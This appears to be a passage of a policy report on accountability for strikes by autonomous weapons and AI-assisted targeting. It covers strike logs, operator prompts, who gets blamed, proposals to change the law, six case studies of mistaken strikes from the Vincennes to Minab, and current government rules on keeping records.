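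The driver's own country could also make a claim against the state that used the munition. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, so the driver's country would not have to prove which crew member was at fault. The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target applies whatever the attacker intended, whereas some lawyers think that the rule against making civilians the object of attack is broken only when the attacker means to target them. The log would be strong evidence that the crew broke the duty to verify, since the second sensor was working and there was time to use it.

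Bo and colleagues explain that a private developer's conduct counts as the state's only if the state directed or controlled it, or later adopted it as its own. But a state that bought the software without a proper weapons review would be responsible for that failure. The main obstacle to a claim against the state is finding a court that can hear it. The International Court of Justice hears only cases between states, and only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. The driver's government may also prefer not to bring a case against a more powerful country over a strike on one truck.

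### How the log could change the verdict

The same strike could leave very different logs.

| What the log shows | What it suggests about the operator |
|---|---|
| A software fault prevented the prompt from appearing | Probably not negligent |
| The operator studied the infrared image for 14 seconds, and it also looked like a launcher | Careful but mistaken |
| The operator dismissed the prompt while rockets were landing beside the crew | Possibly justified |
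| The operator dismissed the prompt after 1.1 seconds, with no danger nearby | Apparently negligent |
| The operator opened the infrared image, typed "might be a tractor, no time to check" with 30 seconds left, and let the munition dive | Apparently reckless |

Without a log, an investigator might be unable to tell these cases apart. The first three operators would remain under suspicion, and the last might escape with a reprimand. A log is especially valuable to an innocent operator when other evidence is misleading. For example, photographs of the wreck might make it look obvious that the vehicle was a truck, even though the munition's own image may have been much less clear.

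A dismissed prompt can show that apparent negligence was in fact recklessness, because it is evidence that the operator knew of the risk. But how quickly the operator dismissed it can support either side. People read about four words a second, so an eight-word prompt takes about two seconds to read. An operator who dismissed it after 1.1 seconds may not have taken it in, which would be careless but not reckless. A prosecutor could reply that the operator had seen the same prompt hundreds of times and recognised it at a glance. The defence could answer that after hundreds of false alarms, the operator no longer associated it with danger.

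The wording of the warning therefore matters. An operator who reads "View vehicle with infrared camera" learns what to do but not what might go wrong. An operator who reads "Two in three labels here are wrong" would find it much harder to deny knowing about the risk, and might also be more likely to look. The army would need to show that the figure was accurate and that operators understood it. If the army displayed the same warning over empty desert, where it was plainly untrue, operators would have good reason to ignore it everywhere.

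### When the nearest person takes the blame

Logs and prompts can also cause the wrong person to be blamed. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" when the human nearest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. The term compares that person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because the blame they take protects the technology and the organisation that built it.

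*War torts* (Crootof, 2016) uses one of Elish's examples, the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board. The aircraft had stalled (its wings no longer produced enough lift), and the crew could have recovered. But the stall alarm stopped when the stall became too severe for its sensors. When the pilot took the right steps and the stall eased, the alarm came back on, as if he had made a mistake. A record of his control movements alone would have made him look simply incompetent. Recordings of the alarm, from flight recorders recovered from the ocean floor two years later, helped investigators understand what had confused him.

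The farm-truck log has a similar bias. Entry 6 identifies operator K3, but no entry identifies the designer who kept the score off the screen, the tester who never tried the software over farmland, or the official who approved it anyway. An investigator who read only this log would find evidence of carelessness by the operator alone.

A fairer record would cover the operator's circumstances as well as their actions. It could show how many munitions the operator was supervising, how long they had been on duty, whether the screen was slow to update, and how often other crews dismissed the same prompt. If almost all crews dismissed it, much of the blame would belong to the commanders who tolerated the habit and the designers who made the prompt so easy to ignore.

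Manufacturers and armies may want prompts because they shift blame to the operator. A company could display "Confirm that target is military" before every strike, knowing that operators cannot confirm it from a blurred image. The prompt would prevent few mistakes, but every log would contain a human confirmation. Investigators should therefore ask whether the operator had the information, time and authority to give a different answer. The log can help if it records the image, how long the operator had, and what happened to operators who said no.

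Automation bias makes it harder to assign blame fairly. Bo and colleagues point out that trust in automated systems, confusing screens and opaque software may keep users from noticing risks at all. This can excuse the operator, but it can also strengthen the case against a commander who knew about the bias and put one tired person in charge of 50 munitions.

### Proposals to change the law

Müller and Simpson propose that the law of war crimes should cover culpably negligent use, which would apply directly to operators who have neither an excuse nor criminal intent. The log would then matter much more, because a prosecutor could win a conviction on evidence of a skipped check without proving what the operator was thinking. The word "culpably" would probably limit the crime to serious lapses. American military law, for example, allows a manslaughter charge for culpable negligence but not for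 simple negligence.

Crootof argues that people should be criminally liable for an autonomous weapon's violations only if they acted wilfully, which includes acting recklessly. The usual reason is that criminal punishment expresses moral condemnation, and "war criminal" seems too severe a label for a 20-year-old who pressed a button too quickly. But many countries already punish people who kill through gross negligence, and international law punishes commanders for crimes they should have known about. The crime Müller and Simpson propose would depart less from existing law if it applied first to commanders, who have more time to think and more information than operators.

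Another proposal is to presume that the supervising commander was negligent whenever an autonomous weapon makes an unlawful strike. The commander would have to prove they took proper care. This would give commanders a strong reason to keep good records, since a missing log would hurt them instead of protecting them. It would also help those bringing a case when the army holds all the evidence.

A presumption that commanders are at fault for unlawful strikes would punish those who are innocent but cannot prove it. Suppose commanders were at fault in 30 of 100 unlawful strikes. Without usable records, the presumption could condemn the 70 innocent commanders. If good logs and decision records allowed 60 of them to clear themselves, it would still condemn ten. That may be tolerable for a reprimand or a claim against the army, but not for a prison sentence. The Rome Statute expressly protects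 defendants from having to disprove their guilt, so the International Criminal Court could not apply such a presumption unless the statute were amended.

Crootof would make the state pay instead. She argues that accidents are inevitable in such complex systems, so autonomous weapons will eventually cause serious violations that nobody intended. *War Torts* therefore proposes treating these violations as torts, which are wrongs that lead to compensation rather than punishment, and making the state liable. A later article, also called *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022), extends the idea beyond autonomous weapons. States would pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts of war, because civilians harmed by a lawful attack currently have no right to compensation.

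Under the broader scheme, the driver's family would need evidence that the munition belonged to that state and caused the death, which a log or even the wreckage could supply. They would not need to prove that the operator was careless. The state would also have more reason to enforce checks. In the earlier model, each check that took an operator 2 units of effort would save 80 units for a state that had to pay for the full harm, so the state would gain by training and supervising its crews until they checked routinely. But the incentive would be weak if payments were small compared with the cost of a war.

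Dickinson doubts that the 2016 version adds much, since states are already responsible for violations of IHL. She also points out that the new claims would face the same problems as existing ones: few international courts could hear them, states rarely sue one another, and national courts would still grant immunity. A treaty could solve these problems by setting up a claims commission open to individuals, but the states most likely to use autonomous weapons would have to agree to it.

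Human Rights Watch expects few governments to accept a scheme that pays victims without proof of fault, and objects that such payments would not provide justice. A family may want a court to say who wronged them, which a payment without a finding of fault does not do. Human Rights Watch thinks neither criminal nor civil law can close the gap in accountability, so it calls for a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

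Bo (2025), in *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, disputes the idea that mistakes in war, whether or not AI causes them, must always leave accountability gaps. The disagreement depends partly on the weapon. Human Rights Watch excludes from its analysis any weapon whose operator can effectively review and veto each strike. The farm-truck operator had a veto and enough time to use it, so military law could deal with their carelessness if the army was willing. An operator who has two seconds to decide, or 100 munitions to watch, can't use a veto effectively.

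If the army removed the 40-second countdown from the munition in the farm-truck example, the log would no longer include entries 4 to 6. The last human decision on record would be the launch at 09:31, half an hour before the software found the truck. A negligence case would then have to rest on what the commander and the operator knew about the farms in area B at launch.

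## What have records shown after mistaken strikes, and who gets to see them?

The six cases in this section show what happens to the evidence after armed forces kill the wrong people. Two involved autonomous weapons (Patriot missile batteries in 2003 and a Russian drone in 2026). People chose the targets in the other four, so those cases show how armed forces treat records but not how autonomous weapons behave.

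### The *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The crew mistook the airliner for a fighter diving at the ship. The ship's Aegis air-defence system tracked the aircraft, but the captain made the decision to fire.

Aegis also saved its data on tape, and an inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the tapes with what the crew remembered. Several sailors recalled the aircraft descending and speeding up, but the tapes recorded a steady climb from take-off until the crew launched the missiles. One operator had reported a military identification code, but the tapes held only a civilian one. Investigators thought he had probably left his equipment set to the range of the airport, where it picked up a military aircraft on the ground.

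The Pentagon had announced on the first day that the aircraft was descending and was outside the commercial air corridor, but the tapes proved both claims wrong. They also showed that the radar had worked, so Fogarty looked for the cause in stress and in how the crew read its instruments. The ship's large screens did not show altitude, so operators had to read it from a small numerical display. Fogarty recommended a study of stress on the crews of such ships, and the Navy later funded years of research into it.

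The Navy punished nobody, and the captain later received a medal for his time in command. The public got an edited version of the report after 47 days. That version did not reveal that the ship had been in Iranian waters, which Newsweek and ABC News reported in 1992. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, without admitting liability.

### The Patriot batteries, 2003

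During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in less than two weeks. The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait in March. The software labelled it as a missile that homes in on radars, and the Patriot crew fired because of that label, killing both people on board. The second was an American F/A-18, whose pilot died on 2 April. According to Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" without intending to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode and launched by itself.

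A British board of inquiry reconstructed how the Tornado's flight path had met the software's criteria for a missile. It also found that the aircraft had not answered the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because of a fault in the aircraft's equipment. The board concluded that if the battery's crew had waited, the software would probably have changed the label as the Tornado's path changed. That finding strongly supports prompting crews to wait, though waiting could have been fatal if the missile had been real.

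The Defense Science Board, an American panel, recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training. It also noted that the identification equipment had performed badly in many exercises over the years before the war, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem.

No one is publicly known to have been prosecuted over either aircraft. Britain published a summary of its inquiry after about 14 months. The American panel released a few pages in 2005 and kept the rest of its report secret.

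It also matters that the two shootdowns were ten days apart. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) warns that a flaw in one autonomous weapon may exist in every other weapon of the same type, so many could fail at once. A record that takes 14 months to reach other crews comes too late to protect them from such failures.

### Kunduz, 2015

On 3 October 2015 an American gunship fired on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour, killing 42 people. The intended target was another building a few hundred metres away. The strike involved no autonomy, as the crew aimed the aircraft's heavy guns by eye and camera.

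The aircraft had taken off early without loading the list of protected sites, and a fault stopped it from sending video to its headquarters. But its crew radioed the target's coordinates about a minute before firing, and nobody at headquarters noticed that they matched the hospital's entry on the list there. MSF also had a record of the calls and text messages in which its staff begged officials to stop the attack.

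American commanders gave several conflicting explanations in the first few days. The investigation replaced them with a detailed timeline, and sixteen people received the administrative penalties described earlier. Almost seven months after the strike, the Pentagon published more than 3,000 pages from the investigation, with many passages blacked out. It does not appear to have released the gunship's video. MSF asked for an inquiry by a standing international fact-finding commission, but the commission needs the consent of the states concerned, and neither the United States nor Afghanistan gave it.

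### Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021, an American drone crew followed a white Toyota through Kabul for about eight hours, believing that the driver was preparing a bomb attack on the airport. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group, and the containers he had been loading held water. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. In this case too, people chose the target and fired the missile.

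Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the drones' video and found that a child was visible about two minutes before the launch. He said the child was easy to see for someone looking for one, but not for a crew under pressure that was expecting a bomber. He blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, and recommended that someone in the room have the job of challenging the crew's assumptions.

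The video alone did not change the official account. America's top general had called the strike "righteous", and the Pentagon admitted the mistake only after a New York Times investigation that used security-camera footage and interviews. Said, who investigated the strike for the military, found no criminal negligence and left discipline to commanders, who recommended no punishments. The Defense Secretary agreed.

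Said presented his findings 66 days after the strike. The newspaper had to sue to get the video and the original investigation. The documents it obtained in 2023 showed that analysts had suspected civilian deaths within minutes of the strike.

### Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they killed 156 people, 120 of them children. Officers had chosen the missiles' target coordinates with help from software, including Maven, so the strike is a case of decision support rather than an autonomous weapon.

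The school stood on land that had once belonged to the naval base next door. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that it had been fenced off by 2016 and its walls later painted blue and pink, but the Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as a military target. An analyst reportedly noticed the change as early as 2019. A U.S. Senate letter (2026), signed by 25 Democrats, cites press reports that the analyst's note went into a program not connected to the targeting database.

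Cohen reports in CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the databases also contained warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency". This resembles the dismissed prompt in the farm-truck example, but on a much larger scale and with weeks of planning instead of 40 seconds.

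A Bloomberg investigation describes a different failure. Its sources said that Maven's recommended targets included the school and that some staff trusted the recommendations too much (cited in EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). According to the same investigation, some staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, which it did not do (cited in Erfan, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, 2026). The command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site.

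These accounts suggest different remedies. If commanders ignored warnings that appeared, more warnings would do little good. If staff assumed the intelligence was current because Maven showed no warning, the software should have displayed how old the intelligence was. Both could be true, since the warnings may have appeared in one program but not the other. In March, officials had told The New York Times that new technology was probably not to blame. A record of what each person's screen displayed would help determine what happened.

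Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. According to Erfan, Palantir has since enabled Maven to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. The evidence has had less effect on what the government says. Cohen reports that within a week, the first two stages of the military's standard damage assessment pointed to an American strike. Yet in June President Trump said, "I don't think it was us", as Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.

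A UN fact-finding mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but the State Department rejects that conclusion. Investigators submitted their report to Central Command, which runs the war, in April. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike, so outsiders do not know whether it has disciplined anyone.

### Zaporizhzhia, 2026

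In July 2026 an autonomous Russian drone killed three civilians in the Zaporizhzhia region of Ukraine. The lawyer Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. Nobody could intervene during the flight, and the drone failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering.

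Ukrainian investigators could examine only the remains of the drone and its victims. Forensic analysis showed that the drone had no link to an operator and steered itself with an ordinary commercial Nvidia chip. The analysis could not show who selected the petrol station, what they knew about the people nearby, or whether testers had ever flown the drone around buildings. If such records exist, they are in Russia, which has no reason to share them with its enemy. No one is known to have faced a penalty, and the public knows about the case through the press.

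Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that when jamming cuts off a drone behind enemy lines, nobody can verify what it detected or targeted, even afterwards. This is true of most one-way munitions, but not of drones that return.

An investigation can sometimes succeed without the cooperation of the weapon's owner. After a missile shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence, relying largely on intercepted calls, photographs and witnesses. But investigators never had enough evidence to prosecute the crew that fired the missile, and the court could not establish exactly why the crew fired. The launcher's own records might have provided the missing evidence on both points.

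### Who controls the record?

In each of these cases, the force that carried out the strike also held the best evidence about it. That force could decide who saw the evidence, how long to keep it and whether to look at it.

Minab shows how much this control matters. The Pentagon gave the investigation to a general from outside Central Command, but the report went back to Central Command, which still held it in July. Cohen's sources said the command had "locked down" what service members told investigators, so that only a handful of officers could read it, while other commanders who could have learned from it were still choosing targets in Iran. They also said nobody had ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which intelligence analysts review all the imagery. An American official replied that the outside investigation was meant to replace that stage, and that the delay came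 from examining errors that went back years. Both explanations are plausible, but neither required withholding the lessons from people planning further strikes.

Evidence can also disappear. ProPublica and The Seattle Times reported in 2012 that dozens of American army units had lost or deleted their field records from Iraq and Afghanistan, in some cases because nobody had told them to keep any. In the Netherlands, a commission that examined a 2015 Dutch air strike that killed at least 70 people in Hawija, Iraq, published its report in January 2025 without the aircraft's video, which the defence ministry had thought lost. The ministry found a copy at an air base a few weeks later. A rule that suspends all deletion as soon as someone reports civilian deaths would cost little, but it wouldn't help when deaths are reported after the data is gone.

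Courts may have no power over an ally's recordings. American pilots killed a British soldier, Matty Hull, in Iraq in 2003, and a cockpit video recorded their distress as they realised their mistake. British officials first told his family that no such video existed. When the coroner asked to use it in 2007, the United States refused, and he could play it in court only after *The Sun* published a leaked copy. He ruled that the killing was unlawful. Hull was a soldier from a close ally, so an Afghan or Iraqi family could expect even less access to such recordings.

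The makers of the software may know little about how it is used. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a report that Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude for intelligence assessments and target identification. In June 2026 The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played at Minab, though he said that a human makes the final decision. If he did not know Claude's role, he could not have checked whether a human made the final decision in that strike. A company that does not know what its software did in a strike cannot correct a fault or warn other customers about it.

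Giving suppliers the full log would create other problems. They would learn military secrets, and they have an interest in blaming the crew. A narrower right would be enough for most purposes. The armed forces could tell a supplier which version of its model they used and share the model's inputs and outputs, with names and places removed. Suppliers should also share information with investigators. Castellanos-Jankiewicz complains that companies guard their commercial secrets fiercely, and an investigator with a complete log of a strike may still need the supplier's test results to interpret it.

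Armed forces may also never record the harm itself. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, argues that Britain's Ministry of Defence, which plans more autonomy in targeting, fails to record civilian harm. The ministry has acknowledged one civilian death from its air campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, in which British aircraft released more than 4,000 bombs and missiles. Such a low figure, from a campaign that included heavy bombing in cities, suggests that the ministry rarely finds out who was in the buildings it hit, though it may have been very careful.

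### What secrecy protects

Armed forces have good reasons to keep some of this information secret. If the army published the farm-truck log, an enemy could learn how far away the munition's camera can recognise a vehicle, what the operator's orders allowed, and how long a launcher has to move before the munition dives. It could also learn that model 17 confuses ladders with launch tubes, and fit its launchers with covers that make them look like farm trucks. Publishing the log might also lead to death threats against operator K3.

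These secrets need protection for different lengths of time. The console's position may be sensitive for a few hours, and a weakness in model 17 may be sensitive until every unit has replaced it. A camera's range could stay sensitive for years, and an informant's name could stay sensitive for decades. A single classification for the whole log therefore keeps most of it secret much longer than necessary.

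The army could release some of the most important entries and give an enemy almost nothing useful. It could say that the screen displayed a prompt, that the operator dismissed it after 1.1 seconds, that the link was working and that nobody had trained the crew for farmland. The Navy made a similar disclosure in 1988, when it described the errors of the *Vincennes* crew within seven weeks, even though the ship carried the Navy's most advanced air-defence system.

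Secrecy can also protect reputations. Cohen's sources said that senior leaders wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when an intelligence assessment contradicted the president's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. Anonymous sources may have their own grievances, but classification can hide facts that embarrass a commander as well as sensitive details such as a camera's range. Someone other than the commander has to decide which information needs to stay secret.

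### Sealed logs and outside custodians

After a serious airline crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board takes the recorders, and the airline cannot decide what happens to them. Investigators hear the full cockpit recording. The law forbids the board to publish the audio, but the board does publish a transcript of the relevant parts, which gives the public enough to judge the investigators' conclusions.

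An army is unlikely to hand live targeting data to an outside body, but it could give it an encrypted copy. The system would encrypt the log and split the key among, for example, the army, an inspector who reports to the legislature, and a judge, so that any two of them could open it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir described a way to do this in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7. The system draws a line that starts at height 7 and rises by a random amount, say 3, with each step. The army receives the line's height after one step (10), the inspector its height after two (13), and the judge its height after three (16). Any two of these points determine the line and therefore its starting height, which is the key. A single point fits a line from any starting height. Real systems use enormous numbers and a kind of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing about the key.

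The army could not then block an investigation by withholding its share, and the inspector could not browse the logs alone. This arrangement, together with hash codes stored outside the crew's reach, would protect the log from being altered or suppressed.

It is harder to decide what should trigger the opening of a log. If the army decides when an incident has occurred, it can keep the inspector out by finding that none has. The rule could instead give the inspector and the judge the right to open a log after any credible report of civilian deaths, including one from a hospital, a journalist or another government. At Minab, they would have had that right within days. The rule would also lead to false reports, some of them from the enemy, so the two might have to open many logs that show nothing wrong. That would take time but give away no secrets, because only these two cleared officials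 would see the logs.

A summary could be due after 90 days, for example, with a written reason for each kind of detail left out. The army would need a way to ask for more time, and in a long war it would probably ask often. Requiring it to ask a judge would still improve on Minab, where no one outside the Pentagon could set a publication date. None of this would help with Zaporizhzhia, because a custodian works only in a state that has agreed to have one, and the states most likely to hide their mistakes are the least likely to agree.

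### Missing evidence and unused evidence

| Case | Best evidence | Official findings published after | Known penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes* | Ship's tapes | 47 days | None |
| Patriot (Tornado) | Flight path and software criteria | About 14 months | None |
| Kunduz | Radio traffic, call records | Almost 7 months | 16 people |
| Kabul | Drone video | 66 days | None |
| Minab | Databases, warnings, interviews | Not yet, after almost 9 months | Unknown |
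| Zaporizhzhia | Wreckage | None from Russia | Unknown |

A missing record was the main obstacle only in Zaporizhzhia, and the missing information may well exist in Russia. In the other five cases, the attacking side had enough evidence to explain most of what went wrong. That evidence corrected false accounts and led to some changes in equipment and training, but to known penalties only after Kunduz. Investigators of the *Vincennes* and Kabul strikes concluded that people had made honest mistakes under pressure, and the records at least partly support that view. The lack of known penalties in the other cases therefore does not prove that commanders protected their own people from punishment.

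Some of the evidence existed before anyone fired. Exercises had exposed the Patriot's identification problem, the hospital in Kunduz was on a list at headquarters, and an analyst had reportedly noticed the school in Minab seven years earlier. Better logs of the final minutes would not have saved the people killed, because someone still had to connect what one part of the organisation knew to what another part was about to do.

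These six notorious cases may make the records look better than they usually are, because a strike that leaves no evidence rarely becomes notorious. For *The Uncounted* (2017), the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes by the American-led coalition in northern Iraq. They found that one in five of the strikes had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate that the coalition acknowledged. They attributed the gap to poor investigations and to a failure to keep the records that investigators would need. Missing records may therefore be a much bigger obstacle to investigating an ordinary strike on a single truck than one that kills 156 people at a school.

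Militaries are often unwilling to act in ordinary cases too. In 2021 The New York Times published more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian deaths, obtained through requests and lawsuits. None included a finding of wrongdoing or a disciplinary action. Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the result afterwards, not whether a human or a machine decides.

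## What do governments now require?

What governments require their forces to record partly determines whether anyone can check a strike afterwards. A treaty or statute binds a defence ministry until other states or legislators agree to change it. A ministry can rewrite or waive its own internal policy, and a draft or declaration is not binding. Most of the detailed rules for modern autonomous weapons are internal policy, and they cover design, training and approval more than what an operator does at the screen.

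### A binding duty for the simplest weapons

The clearest binding duty to keep records covers land mines, the simplest autonomous weapons. A 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) requires forces that lay mines to record the number, type and location of the mines and when they laid them. Once the fighting ends, they must use these records to protect civilians. The United States, Russia, China, Israel, Ukraine and Britain have joined the protocol. Governments also discuss newer autonomous weapons under the CCW, at meetings in Geneva.

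Mine-clearance teams use these records to find where to dig. The records need not include the name of the officer who chose the field or the reasons for choosing it, so they are a kind of log but not decision records. The protocol has no inspectors, but it is a useful precedent because the main military powers have already accepted a treaty that specifies what soldiers must record in wartime.

### The American directive

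The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, is internal policy. It requires a weapon's interface to be readily understandable to trained operators, to give them "transparent feedback on system status", and to have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

The first edition, from 2012, called for "traceable" rather than "transparent" feedback. "Traceable" suggests a record that someone can check later, while a display can be transparent without saving anything. The Pentagon may only have wanted a clearer word, but the change removed the word in the interface rules that came closest to requiring a log.

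The directive still lists "traceable" as one of the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI. There it means the relevant staff should understand the technology and be able to audit its data sources, methods and design documents. An investigator could learn from such documents how engineers trained model 17, but not that operator K3 dismissed a prompt.

Other provisions of the directive come closer to requiring an event log. Before some autonomous weapons enter service, senior officials must verify that someone will monitor them for changes in surroundings, data and use that could lead to failures. The directive defines failure to include human error and faulty interaction between people and machines. Without a record of what crews did, it would be hard to notice that they had begun to dismiss prompts. But the directive does not specify which data to collect or how long to keep them, so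 a programme might rely on maintenance reports and an occasional survey of crews.

The closest thing to a prompt in the directive is the rule that if an attack goes beyond the intended time or area, the weapon must end it or get further input from the operator. This rule would not have helped the farmer, because the munition struck within its permitted time and area. The directive does not require a weapon to prompt the operator to confirm that they have used a second sensor.

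The senior review records a different decision, which is whether to have the weapon at all. Three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. The Pentagon's policy chief and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The research chief joins them for the first approval and the acquisition chief for the second.

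Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden attacks by missiles and other equipment. A ship's Phalanx gun would normally be exempt, but the farm-truck munition would not, because it searches an area for targets. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

The directive excludes systems that are not weapons. A targeting decision-support system such as Maven therefore probably falls outside it.

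These rules may be about to change. According to CSIS, the presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September. Tan's July article in Just Security described the update as pending. If the Pentagon has since issued it, some of the 2023 wording may no longer apply.

### A proposed American statute

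The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed going further in its draft of the 2027 defence authorisation act, which it finished on 10 June (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The draft would turn the directive's review process into law, require weapons to keep records of "target selection data and logic", and set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

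This would be a real logging duty, but it focuses mainly on the machine. In the farm-truck log, it would clearly cover the camera image and the label with its score of 0.81. It might not cover the prompt or the operator's dismissal of it 1.1 seconds later, because neither was part of how the software selected the target. Adding the words "and operator inputs" would fix this.

The repository could spread warnings between units, which the Patriot crews of 2003 badly needed. But it would depend partly on operators reporting their own near misses, so they would probably need legal protection like that given to Danish air traffic controllers.

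The draft had support from both parties. It largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, which the Republican majority accepted into the committee's text. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the committee does not oppose the weapons. The draft is not binding unless both chambers of Congress pass it and it becomes law.

### Britain, NATO and the Political Declaration

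Three other texts apply to military AI in general.

| Text | Legal force | Relevant content | Closest feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSP 936, the British defence ministry's AI directive (2024) | Internal policy | Project teams assess and document ethical risks, and each main branch has a senior officer responsible for AI | Decision records, made before use |
| NATO's principles of responsible use (2021) | Political commitment by allies | AI should be traceable, understandable and open to review | None specified |
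| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy (2023) | Voluntary | Staff should be able to audit design documents, and training should reduce automation bias | None specified |

JSP 936 covers everything from office software to weapons, so it does not specify what a strike log should record. But if a risk assessment made under it had warned that the software might confuse farm vehicles with launchers, the officials who approved the software could not say after a strike that nobody had foreseen the problem. Britain also said in 2022 that weapons which identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". Even a careless operator with a countdown and an abort button might satisfy that requirement.

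NATO lists traceability alongside explainability, but it leaves the methods to its members. One ally could read the principle as requiring a full log of every strike, and another as requiring good engineering documents. This flexibility helps allies agree on the principle but makes it harder to show that one of them has broken it.

The United States launched the Political Declaration, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. The declaration's recommendation on automation bias could lead a state to adopt better prompts, but no one would have the authority to object if the state only held a one-hour lecture on the subject.

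### The European logging duty

Unlike these military texts, the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. Organisations that use such systems must generally keep the logs for at least six months.

The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as software that searches for faces in a crowd. The log must record when each use began and ended, which database the software searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. In general, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though European or national law can exempt the police. These rules require much of an event log, part of a decision record and the second approval discussed earlier.

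None of this applies to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act may therefore require a log to name the people who checked whether a face belonged to a suspect, but it requires no record of who checked whether a truck was a rocket launcher. It gives two reasons for the exclusion: defence is mainly a matter for member states, and public international law is the better framework for military AI. These are reasonable grounds for letting others make the rules, but international law does not yet contain a matching duty to keep such records for autonomous weapons.

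The exclusion depends on how people use a system rather than who builds it. If a company sells the same vehicle-recognition software to an army and a border agency, the Act can apply to the border agency's version. The company might then have to build a recorder for the border agency but could leave it switched off for the army.

### China, Russia, Israel and Ukraine

Official statements from these countries give little idea of what their weapon crews must record. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, China distinguished "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. A weapon is unacceptable if it is lethal, indiscriminate and fully autonomous, learns beyond what people expect, and cannot be stopped once launched. The farm-truck munition would be acceptable with or without a log, because its operator could stop it.

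At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate said that human control is important but that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Under that approach, Russia could order its crews to keep good logs, but other states could not hold it to that order.

The Israeli military told The Guardian in 2024 that its directives require analysts to independently examine the targets its software identifies. This check is like the second view in the earlier list of prompts, but it is hard to verify later unless someone records it.

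Ukraine has given its drone units a reason to record strikes. Units upload video of the targets they hit, officials confirm the hits, and the units earn points they can exchange for equipment. This produces a large archive of strikes. But units earn points for destruction rather than care, and a crew has little reason to upload a video of a mistake.

Armed forces can also require logging through classified orders or contracts with suppliers. A country's weapons may therefore keep logs even if the country has published no rule requiring them, but outsiders could not check whether crews follow an unpublished rule.

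### The Geneva draft

The expert group under the CCW worked from 2024 to 2026 on a "rolling text", a set of possible rules that the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised. The 18 December 2025 version, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), would have states limit the types of target a weapon can attack, how long and over what area it operates, and how many attacks it makes. Without a record of the weapon's settings, nobody could later show whether a commander had respected those limits.

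Box V, the draft's section on accountability, says that states "should" provide understandable interfaces, guidance for personnel, and training in the weapons' limits. It uses the stronger word "must" when it requires effective ways to investigate and report incidents that may have violated IHL. The draft does not mention logs or decision records, so it leaves open whether an effective investigation needs them. An army could argue that interviewing the crew is enough, and a critic could reply that the farm-truck strike could not be investigated effectively without the log.

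It also does not mention prompts, though it calls on states to reduce automation bias as much as possible. A state could meet that request with enforced pauses and second views, or with training alone.

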